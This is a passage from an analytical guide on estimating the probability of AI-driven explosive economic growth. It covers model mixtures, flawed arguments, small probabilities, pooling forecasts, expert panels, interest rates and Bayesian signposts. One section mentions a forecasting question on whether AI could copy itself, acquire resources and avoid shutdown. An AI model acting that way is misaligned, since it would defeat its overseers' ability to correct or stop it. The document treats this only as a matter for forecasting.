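In the running example, the evaluator starts with a probability of about 1%. The research feedback loop could raise it, but delays would reverse much of the increase. A weighted mixture of models combines these considerations into one probability. The evaluator describes two or more ways the world might work, estimates the chance of the event under each, and weights each estimate by the probability that its description is correct.

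### A mixture of two models

In a slow model, AI keeps improving but spreads through the economy roughly as earlier technologies did. In a fast model, AI systems can do nearly all work within a few years, including physical work, and each generation speeds up the development of the next. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that 30% growth by 2031 has a 40% chance under the fast model and a 0.5% chance under the slow one, and that the fast model has a 10% chance of being right. The overall probability is

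0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 4.45%

These inputs combine the earlier steps. The 10% could be the product of a 50% chance that the returns to research are high enough for progress to accelerate, a 40% chance that AI then does nearly all of its own research by 2029, and a 50% chance that it also learns physical work in time. The 40% could be the product of an 80% chance that no long slowdown intervenes and a 50% chance that AI then spreads early enough to produce a full calendar year of 30% growth. The slow model gets less than the starting probability of 1% because that figure already included some chance of an acceleration caused by AI, which the fast model now covers.

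Four of the 4.45 percentage points come from the fast model, so the weight on that model largely decides the answer:

| Weight on the fast model | Slow model gives 0.1% | Slow model gives 0.5% | Slow model gives 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50% | 0.90% | 1.39% |
| 5% | 2.10% | 2.48% | 2.95% |
| 10% | 4.09% | 4.45% | 4.90% |
| 20% | 8.08% | 8.40% | 8.80% |

Doubling the weight on the fast model from 10% to 20% almost doubles the overall probability, whereas doubling the slow model's estimate from 0.5% to 1% adds less than half a percentage point. A month spent on whether the fast model is right would therefore be more useful than another month spent on historical growth rates.

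The 40% matters as much as the weight, and it is generous, because AI would have to spread far faster than electric motors did. An evaluator who finds such rapid spread implausible might cut the 40% to 10%, which lowers the mixture to 1.45%, though the inputs are too uncertain for the decimal places to mean much.

Using two models also guards against trusting a single picture of the future too much. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, analysed his readers' forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. He asked for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On a question about how AI would rank in programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain the answer. He found the same overconfidence on every question.

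### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculation of a very small risk can be less reliable than the risk is small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts give a catastrophe a one-in-a-billion chance, they have calculated its chance if their argument is sound. The full probability is

P(event) = P(event if sound) × P(sound) + P(event if flawed) × P(flawed)

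Suppose experts put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but their argument has one chance in a thousand of containing a serious flaw. If the argument is flawed, the catastrophe has one chance in a thousand of happening. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake.

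Serious flaws may well be more common than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. They also cite hospital studies in which staff got 1–2% of drug doses wrong. One safety study for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven, New York, put the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the argument. The accelerator had run for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in the safety case. Their corrected estimate was even lower, but nobody knew that during those five years.

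*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a chance below one in 10⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to justify a probability that small. The bell curve fitted earlier to economic growth has the same problem, since it gave 30% growth a chance of about one in 10⁷² in any year. If the bell curve has a 1% chance of being the wrong model, and such growth has a 1% chance if it is wrong, the probability of such growth is one in 10,000, to which the bell curve's own figure adds practically nothing.

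This correction hardly changes moderate estimates, but it lowers very high ones, such as a near-certain forecast of infinite output. The evaluator must also estimate how likely the event is if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues consider the hardest number to estimate. Refuting an argument against explosive growth does not show that explosive growth is likely. For example, an evaluator who stopped believing that bottlenecks would limit growth would base the probability on the remaining evidence rather than default to 50%.

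A low estimate is safer when several independent arguments support it, because all of them would have to fail for the estimate to be too low. Defending a probability of 0.1% for explosive growth therefore requires several arguments that don't share an assumption. The arguments from steady past growth, slow diffusion and physical bottlenecks are not fully independent, because each assumes in part that the economy needs people for some essential work. If AI could do all of that work, all three would become weaker at once.

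### Stories and chains of steps

Adding details to a prediction makes it less likely to come true, but can make it seem more likely. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that, in that same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high, even though relations could also be suspended without an invasion.

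Random error may partly explain why people sometimes judge two things together to be likelier than one of them alone. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) argues that noise in people's judgements accounts for such biases, and describes an experiment on Irish weather in which people judged the chance of a day being cold, windy, or both. If most cold days are also windy, "cold and windy" is almost as likely as "cold", so a small random error can make it seem likelier.

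A scenario that leads from an AI programmer in 2027 to robot factories in 2029 and 30% growth in 2030 cannot be more likely than 30% growth in 2030 by any route. If it has five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has only about a 33% chance. Sceptics' scenarios, such as one in which a chip shortage leads to a collapse in investment and then to new laws, have the same weakness. A detailed scenario can still be useful, because it may reveal a route that the evaluator had overlooked.

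Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can also make the answer far too low. In August 2015 the American election forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance of surviving each one, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but a candidate who survives three stages has shown strengths that should help him in the next three. A 70% chance at each stage would have given about 12%.

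The 10% weight on the fast model came from such a chain, with chances of 50%, 40% and 50%. AI that had mastered its own research would probably help to design robots as well, so the chance that it learns physical work must account for that help. Raising the three chances to 60%, 50% and 60% increases the weight to 18%. Lowering every step a little to be cautious therefore produces an extreme answer. The chain may also omit other routes, such as a new kind of AI that needs far less research. It helps to estimate the probability of the final event directly as well, and to look for the reason if the two answers differ widely.

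### Judging very small probabilities

Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 0.1% and 1%. Morris and the Forecasting Research Institute (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explain that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight once someone asks about them. Khaw, Stevens and Woodford (2021), however, note in *Individual Differences in the Perception of Probability* that many experiments have found that people overestimate low probabilities, while others have found no average bias or a bias towards the extremes. It would therefore be a mistake to divide every small estimate by a standard factor.

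Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says that most evidence about how to forecast comes from questions whose true answer is between 20% and 80% (80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). He adds that researchers don't know how to get good forecasts of low-probability events.

The form of the question can greatly change the estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public, people gave much lower estimates of extinction risk when asked for odds instead of a percentage. The odds version listed examples, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Its median answer for human extinction before 2100 was 1 in 15 million. The examples may have pulled people towards tiny numbers, and a percentage scale may pull them towards 1%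 or more, so neither version clearly shows what people believe.

In 2023 the institute planned to test whether skilled forecasters gave consistent estimates of tiny probabilities, and whether they were accurate in simulated worlds where researchers know the right answer. It was also trying out comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than the risk of being struck by lightning. A reader of Morris's post suggested asking first for a rough range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, then for a number within it.

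Forecasters seem to handle small probabilities better when they have data. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts and superforecasters gave almost the same chance, about 0.004%, that natural causes such as asteroids would cause human extinction by 2100. For extinction caused by AI, the AI experts gave 3% and the superforecasters 0.38%. Lack of evidence about AI is therefore probably a bigger problem than an inability to handle small probabilities.

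Comparing a small probability to a run of coin flips can make it easier to judge. The chance of getting seven heads in a row is about 0.8%, and the chance of ten in a row is about 0.1%. Someone who gives explosive growth a 0.1% chance should be willing to say that it is about as unlikely as ten heads in a row.

### Why results barely grade these forecasts

If the true chance of an event is 1%, a forecaster who says 5% has exaggerated it fivefold. The average cost in Brier score is only (0.05 − 0.01)², or 0.0016 per question, the same as for saying 54% when the truth is 50%. The average cost in logarithmic score is

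0.01 × ln(0.01/0.05) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.95) ≈ 0.025

which is nearly eight times the cost of saying 54% instead of 50%. But even the logarithmic score needs many outcomes.

If an event doesn't happen, that result favours a 1% forecast over a 5% forecast by only 1.04 to 1. If the same two forecasts are made for ten separate events and none of them happens, the ratio is 1.5 to 1, and for a hundred events it is about 62 to 1. A weather service can collect a hundred separate cases quickly, but forecasters of a fast transition can't, because their questions about output, jobs and automated research depend largely on the same developments in AI.

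Researchers can also wait to see whether long-range forecasts come true. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, graded forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. They chose subjects where change is rare, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons. But this method is too slow to show a government deciding what to do about AI in 2027 whose forecasts to trust.

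### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters without waiting for an outcome. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two separate groups and pay each person according to how close their answer is to the other group's median. If people expect the other group to look hard for the truth, their best strategy is to do the same. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose using the method for risks where forecasts can't be scored in time.

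In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on questions that did have answers. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants predicted ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lottery.

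On the main measure, the group with prizes for matching the superforecasters was as accurate as the group with prizes for accuracy, and both beat the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group. The experiment is good evidence that matching prizes make people try, but it involved ordinary quantities a few weeks ahead, not rare events years away. Karger and colleagues then had two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimate how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change US deaths from Covid-19.

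The method also rewards people for agreeing on a mistake. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They can win by all answering zero. Karger and colleagues show that this strategy fails if everyone knows that at least one of them will honestly research the answer. But even careful researchers can make the same mistake, as experts and superforecasters did in 2022 about AI and mathematics.

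Reciprocal scoring can discourage people from using what they know. If someone had heard of an unpublished breakthrough at an AI company, taking it into account would move their forecast away from the other group's median. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams to reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams help much less when the information is a company secret than when it is in an obscure article.

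### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people look for who predicted it and who failed to. A few economists became well known for having warned of the financial crisis of 2007–08. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning. The scientists later won their appeal.

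Judging forecasters only on disasters that happened rewards those who always predict disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated outcomes that were partly predictable. One forecaster knew everything that anyone could know in advance, and another always predicted the long-run average. A third, the "extremist", had the first forecaster's knowledge but added 2.5 to every prediction, even though most outcomes lay between −2 and 2. The table shows their average squared errors, where lower is better.

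| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best informed | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist forecaster did by far the worst overall but the best on extreme outcomes. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the resulting incentive to exaggerate. Forecasters face no penalty for false alarms if nobody checks them, and they benefit greatly from one correct alarm. Judging forecasters only on uneventful years is just as misleading, because it rewards people who always say that nothing will happen.

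A fair judge of someone's warnings selects forecasts by what the person said, regardless of what happened. For example, the judge could take every event to which the person gave a 10% chance, including those that never happened, and check whether about 10% of them occurred.

Lerch and colleagues also describe scoring rules that emphasise extreme outcomes without rewarding exaggeration. For the running example, forecasters could state the chance that growth in a given year will be no higher than each of several levels, such as 10%, 15% and 30%. The score is

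sum over all levels of: weight × (stated chance − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if growth was at or below that level and 0 if it was above. The judge chooses the weights in advance and scores every year, whether or not anything unusual happened. A year of 12% growth would then distinguish between forecasters even though the 30% forecast had not come true. In the simulations, scores of this kind put the extremist last again, although they were generally no better than ordinary scores at detecting which of two forecasts was more accurate.

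### Pooling different people's numbers

Suppose three forecasters give explosive growth probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The median is 1% and the mean is 7%. A third method uses odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Multiplying the three odds, taking the cube root and converting the result back into a probability gives about 1.3%. This is the geometric mean of odds. The methods also react very differently when one person changes their answer:

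| Method | Original answers | 20% becomes 60% | 0.1% becomes one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Mean | 7.0% | 20.4% | 7.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 2.4% | 0.14% |

The mean is right when the numbers come from rival models, exactly one model is correct, and each is equally likely to be. It is then the mixture calculation with equal weights. The mean is harder to defend when the highest number comes from someone who exaggerates, because that number largely determines the result.

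The geometric mean of odds makes more sense when forecasters have similar evidence and their errors are multiplicative, so that being ten times too high is about as likely as being ten times too low. But one overconfident sceptic can distort it, and a single answer of 0% makes the result zero. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) describes a related method that adjusts the logarithm of the odds to correct systematic distortions. Choosing the right adjustment requires a record of forecasts whose outcomes are known, which doesn't exist for fast transitions.

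The median is safest for a large panel in which some people may have misread the question or given a careless answer. Karger and colleagues used it in reciprocal scoring to prevent a few extreme answers from determining the result. But it may not reflect a large minority's views at all. If 51 people say 0.1% and 49 say 20%, the median is 0.1%, even if the 49 have better evidence.

The method of pooling estimates matters most when people disagree strongly. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karger describes a project with 22 participants, some worried about AI and the others sceptical. The worried group gave AI a 25% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave it 0.1%. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged. The mean of the two figures is about 12.6%, and the geometric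 mean of odds is about 1.8%. Neither number represents what either group believes, so anyone who publishes a pooled estimate should publish the separate ones beside it.

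## Comparing the estimate with expert panels, bets and market prices

An evaluator whose estimate for the running example is 1.5% or 4.5% can compare it with the forecasts of expert panels, public forecasting sites and investors. A large gap may mean that the estimate contains a mistake, or only that the two numbers describe different events. Most published forecasts give a date for AGI and don't cover economic output.

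### Forecasts of AGI side by side

The LEAP panel last answered questions about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the results. Metaculus is a public website that combines forecasts from its users, who don't stake money on them. Its dates in the table come from its list of AGI questions on 26 July 2026. The AI Impacts dates come from its December 2024 survey.

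| Forecasters | What has to happen | Condition | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Most panellists agree that an AI on sale beats the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a set of mental tests, without robotics | None | August 2028 |
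| Metaculus, "general AI" | One system passes a hard conversation test and several knowledge tests, and has general robotic skills | None | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | No major disruption to science | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | None | 2098 |

All these forecasts were made before OpenAI's mathematical results of autumn 2026 and METR's report on Anthropic, so the same people might give earlier dates now.

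LEAP's median date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40% (80% of 50%). The same calculation lowers the experts' conditional chances of 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 to 20% and 60%. On a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, about seven years later than the conditional median. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

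Even without that correction, LEAP experts and Metaculus users are about 18 years apart. Comparisons in which either the question or the people stayed the same help show how much of a gap is real disagreement. LEAP experts and superforecasters hardly disagree, since their answers to the same question differed by only three years. The gap between AI Impacts' two dates comes mostly from differences between the questions, because the same pool of researchers answered both.

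LEAP and Metaculus differ in both their definitions and their forecasters. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that Metaculus's definition includes robotics, so meeting it may be harder than doing remote office work. But the definition doesn't require long projects or original scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Metaculus's users also seem to be unusually interested in AI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters using the same definition gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. Metaculus users now expect AGI much earlier. The definition can't explain this gap, but the timing partly can, because the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT appeared.

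In 2022, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the experts did. But in the 2026 survey, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

Medians also don't show how unsure people are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Even if all the experts agreed, their forecasts would still cover a wide range of dates.

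### From AGI to economic growth

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can help check the running example's 10% weight on the fast model. That model requires AI to do nearly all work within a few years, including physical work, which LEAP's definition of AGI excludes. Since LEAP experts give AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039, they would probably give the fast model much less than 10%. Metaculus users might give it more, but a system could pass the tests in Metaculus's definition without being able to do nearly all work.

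The LEAP panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance, and superforecasters gave almost the same figures. An evaluator who thinks AI can't matter much by 2040 disagrees with both groups. But a high rating doesn't imply 30% growth, since farming changed human life completely while output took centuries to double.

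Panels that forecast growth directly give much lower numbers. Even when economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues assumed rapid AI progress by 2030, their median forecast for US growth in the late 2040s was 3.5% a year. A median doesn't show how likely they thought an extreme result was, but it suggests most would find 4.45% too high for the running example.

### Twenty-two people who disagreed

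The 22 people whom Karger described answered the same questions about human extinction, so different definitions can't explain their dispute. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe this adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the opponents worked together to find evidence that would change their minds. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers began their search for the worried participants with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

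Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met an opponent by video every two weeks, when each had to summarise the other's view. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to the response of governments and the public to AI risk, not to the sceptics' arguments.

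The organisers and participants also thought of about 250 near-term questions that might change someone's mind. They chose 33 for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each and studied four in more depth. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a yes by 2030 (2070 for one question about growth) and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers then calculated how much people's forecasts would change, on average, if they learned the answer.

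The most useful question for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance by the end of 2030, and the median worried participant gave it 25%. One typical pair, under the invented names Blake and Yael, gave these chances of catastrophe:

| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, worried | Gap in percentage points |
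|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If yes | 0.2% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If no | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Their combined forecast put the chance of a yes at 22%. Weighting the gap after a yes and the gap after a no by their probabilities gives an expected gap of just under 22 points, about one point less than before. On the researchers' logarithmic measure, learning the answer would remove about 5% of the disagreement. A yes would push this pair further apart, even though the median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%.

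Of the questions due to be settled by 2030, the most informative for each side was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Sceptics would change their forecasts most if superforecasters became more worried, and the worried group would do so if at least three of five named AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, halved their estimates of the risk. The median person on each side said that average US economic growth of 4% or more from 2023 to 2030 would not change their forecast at all.

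Over longer periods, the two sides were much closer. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outdo people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or another very bad outcome within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. Much of their dispute is therefore about how quickly powerful AI would change the world.

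One forecast from the project puts an upper limit on the probability of the running example, growth of 30% by 2031. The median sceptic gave a 2% chance to growth above 15% in some year before 2070, and the median worried participant gave it 43%. Growth of 30% by 2031 would also count as growth above 15% before 2070, so nobody can consistently give it a higher probability. The median sceptic's limit is therefore 2%. The worried group's 43% is too high to be a useful limit, because most of that probability could fall in the four decades after 2031. Both figures date from 2023. They also don't show how common either view is, because the organisers chose participants who disagreed strongly.

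### What interest rates should do

Investors' beliefs affect prices, and investors lose money when they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise if investors expected AI to cause either explosive growth or extinction. People who expect to be much richer or dead soon have less reason to save, and those who expect to be richer also have more reason to borrow. Less saving and more borrowing raise rates. In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues noted that real rates for periods of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

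A simple model shows the size of the effect. Assume logarithmic utility, which means that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. The one-year real rate is then given by

1 + real rate = (1 + time preference) / average of 1/(1 + growth)

where time preference is how much less people value well-being next year than this year, and the average covers all the growth rates they think possible. With 1% time preference and certain growth of 2%, the rate is 1.01 × 1.02 − 1, or about 3.0%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that growth will be 30% next year. The average becomes 0.95/1.02 + 0.05/1.30, or about 0.970, and the rate rises to about 4.1%.

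| Chance of 30% growth next year | One-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.02% |
| 0.1% | 3.04% |
| 1% | 3.24% |
| 5% | 4.14% |
| 10% | 5.29% |

If investors gave explosive growth a 50% chance, the rate would be over 15%, which would be easy to recognise. Small probabilities are much harder to detect. A 5% chance would give a rate of 4.1%, but so would expected ordinary growth of 3.1%, or a 1.1% chance of extinction within the year. And if investors saw both a 5% chance of explosive growth and a 4% chance of output falling by a fifth, the two effects would cancel and the rate would be 3.0%.

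The running example is even harder to detect in interest rates because it covers five years. Suppose growth is 30% in one of those years and 2% in the other four. A 1% chance of this would raise the yearly rate on a five-year loan by about 0.04 percentage points, and a 4.45% chance would raise it by about 0.20. Bond yields often move by more than that difference within weeks for reasons unrelated to AI. Interest rates can therefore be evidence against a claim that investors consider explosive growth likely, but they can't show whether the right probability is 1% or 4.45%.

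### Bond prices around AI releases

Changes in interest rates when news arrives may be more informative than their level. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it and holds it until it matures. They chose bonds because a company's share price may rise only because investors expect that company to make more profit.

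Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. To test whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates with the same number in each year. After correcting for testing many bonds, they found that chance alone would produce a change this large about 4% of the time (p = 0.04) over 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% of the time over 30 days. A second test, which shifted the whole series of yields backwards and forwards in time, gave 8% and 15%. This is moderate evidence of a real effect. Over half of the releases were in 2025, when the periods around them overlapped heavily.

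Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which Metaculus's forecast date for general AI moved earlier, and showed no significant change around the other 13. Rates therefore fell with good news about AI progress, whereas the simple argument implies that they should rise.

In a standard model, the average release would have lowered investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points. Alternatively, it would have cut about 0.1 percentage points from the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. But Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations in which expected growth rises. AI profits might go to rich people who save much of their income and buy bonds, or higher tax revenue might make government debt safer. The data can't show which explanation is right. The study suggests that investors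 take AI seriously, but it doesn't show how likely they think a fast transition is.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by the economist Dan Björkegren, finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, whose weights anyone can download. This may be because investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely.

### Why prices may mislead

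Investors can be wrong. US share prices reached a record on 19 February 2020, when Covid-19 was already spreading outside China. Even an investor who sees such a mistake may be unable to correct the price. Someone who expects explosive growth in 2031 could bet on higher interest rates now, but might lose money for years before other investors agreed.

The gains may also go to only a few people. If the owners of AI companies received nearly all the extra output, everyone else would have no reason to borrow against a richer future. Some might save more because they feared losing their jobs, which would push interest rates down. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. For example, people might save for expensive treatments that they expect AI to produce and that would add decades to their lives, even if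 they also expect to be richer.

The historical evidence on growth and interest rates is mixed. According to Andrews and Farboodi, a later version of the paper by Chow and colleagues finds that countries with higher actual and expected growth tend to have higher medium-term real rates. Earlier studies, many of which used shorter-term rates, found a weak or negative connection.

Extinction is especially hard to bet on, because nobody could collect a profit afterwards. An investor who expects it can spend savings early, but betting on higher interest rates would help only if other investors came to fear extinction too while there was still time to spend the money.

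### Bets on the end of the world

Someone who bets that the world will end could not collect or spend the winnings afterward, so the other bettor can pay in advance. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately. If AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation.

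The bet works like a loan from Caplan to Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky doesn't have to repay if the world ends. Doubling the money in 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year after inflation. If Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow at 3%, the bet would be worth taking only if he thought the world had more than about a 27% chance of ending. But if he could otherwise borrow only at 6%, it would be a good deal even if he thought the chance was zero. So we can't infer either man's probability from the bet's terms unless we also know how each values money now compared with money in 2030. Caplan also has to trust that Yudkowsky will be able and willing to pay.

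Nobody needs to pay in advance for a bet on explosive growth, because both sides should be around to collect. But market prices can overstate small probabilities when a bet takes years to settle. Suppose a betting site sells a contract for $5 that pays $100 if the running example comes true. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% could take the other side by putting up $95. The expected profit is 0.99 × $5 − 0.01 × $95, or $4. Over five years that is a return of less than 1% a year, so a savings account would probably be better, and the price could stay at 5% even if most traders thought the chance was 1%. If the same contract settled in six months, the $4 would be a return of over 8% a year, and traders would have a much better reason to correct the price.

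## Revising the estimate as evidence arrives

An evaluator who has reached 4.45% for the running example needs a rule for changing it when news arrives. The rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a scenario is true than if it is false. By Bayes' theorem,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 4.45% means odds of 0.0445/0.9555, or about 0.047. If the evaluator then sees evidence that is three times as likely in a world heading for 30% growth as in any other, the odds triple to about 0.14. The new probability is 0.14/1.14, or about 12%.

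| Likelihood ratio | 4.45% becomes |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.5% |
| 1/3 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 4.45% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 10 | 32% |

If seeing an event would raise the estimate, not seeing it must lower the estimate. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2027 if explosive growth is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. Its occurrence would have a likelihood ratio of 3. Its absence would have a ratio of 0.4/0.8, or one half, which would lower an estimate of 4.45% to 2.3%. When people revise their forecasts only after dramatic news, the forecasts drift upwards because people never lower them for the months when nothing happens.

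The update also depends on which claim the ratio applies to. Most news about AI is evidence for the fast model, in which AI soon does nearly all work, and under that model 30% growth has only a 40% chance. A ratio of 3 in favour of the fast model raises its weight from 10% to 25%, and the overall probability of 30% growth to 10%, instead of the 12% that would result from applying the ratio directly to 30% growth.

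### Choosing signposts

A signpost is an observation named in advance that would count for or against a scenario. A good one is much more likely under one model than under the other, and it arrives early enough to be useful. The chances in this table are invented.

| Signpost | If fast | If slow | Ratio if yes | Ratio if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores on a new programming test double by the end of 2027 | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 0.25 |
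| By the end of 2027, outside auditors confirm that AI chooses and runs most research projects at a leading developer | 60% | 10% | 6 | 0.44 |
| By the end of 2028, robots do a tenth of the work on new warehouses in some large country | 40% | 4% | 10 | 0.63 |
| US output per hour worked grows by at least 5% in 2028 | 40% | 2% | 20 | 0.61 |

Test scores attract the most attention, but another record would be weak evidence for either model, because both predict that AI will keep improving. A failure to improve would be more informative. The second signpost is skill at choosing goals, which AI still lacked in 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was much worse at choosing goals.

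The productivity figure has the highest ratio, but it wouldn't come out until early 2029. It also needs a safeguard against recessions, because output per hour can jump when low-paid jobs are lost first, as happened in 2020. World economic growth of 15% in 2030 would be even stronger evidence, but it would come too late to be of almost any use as a warning.

A signpost should have a date after which its absence counts against the prediction. In 2025 Anthropic predicted that AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most subjects would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a reply whose author expected the prediction to be clearly false by the middle of 2027. The reply also described a less dramatic outcome for early 2027, in which AI perhaps doubles the speed of research engineering at the leading companies and completes a full day's task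 more often than not. Because both forecasts cover early 2027, readers can check which was closer.

An indicator that combines several companies can accelerate even when none of the companies is growing faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd noted that the combined revenue of leading AI companies had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. If one company earns $3 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 5.1-fold in the first year and 6.7-fold in the second.

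### Indicators that share a cause

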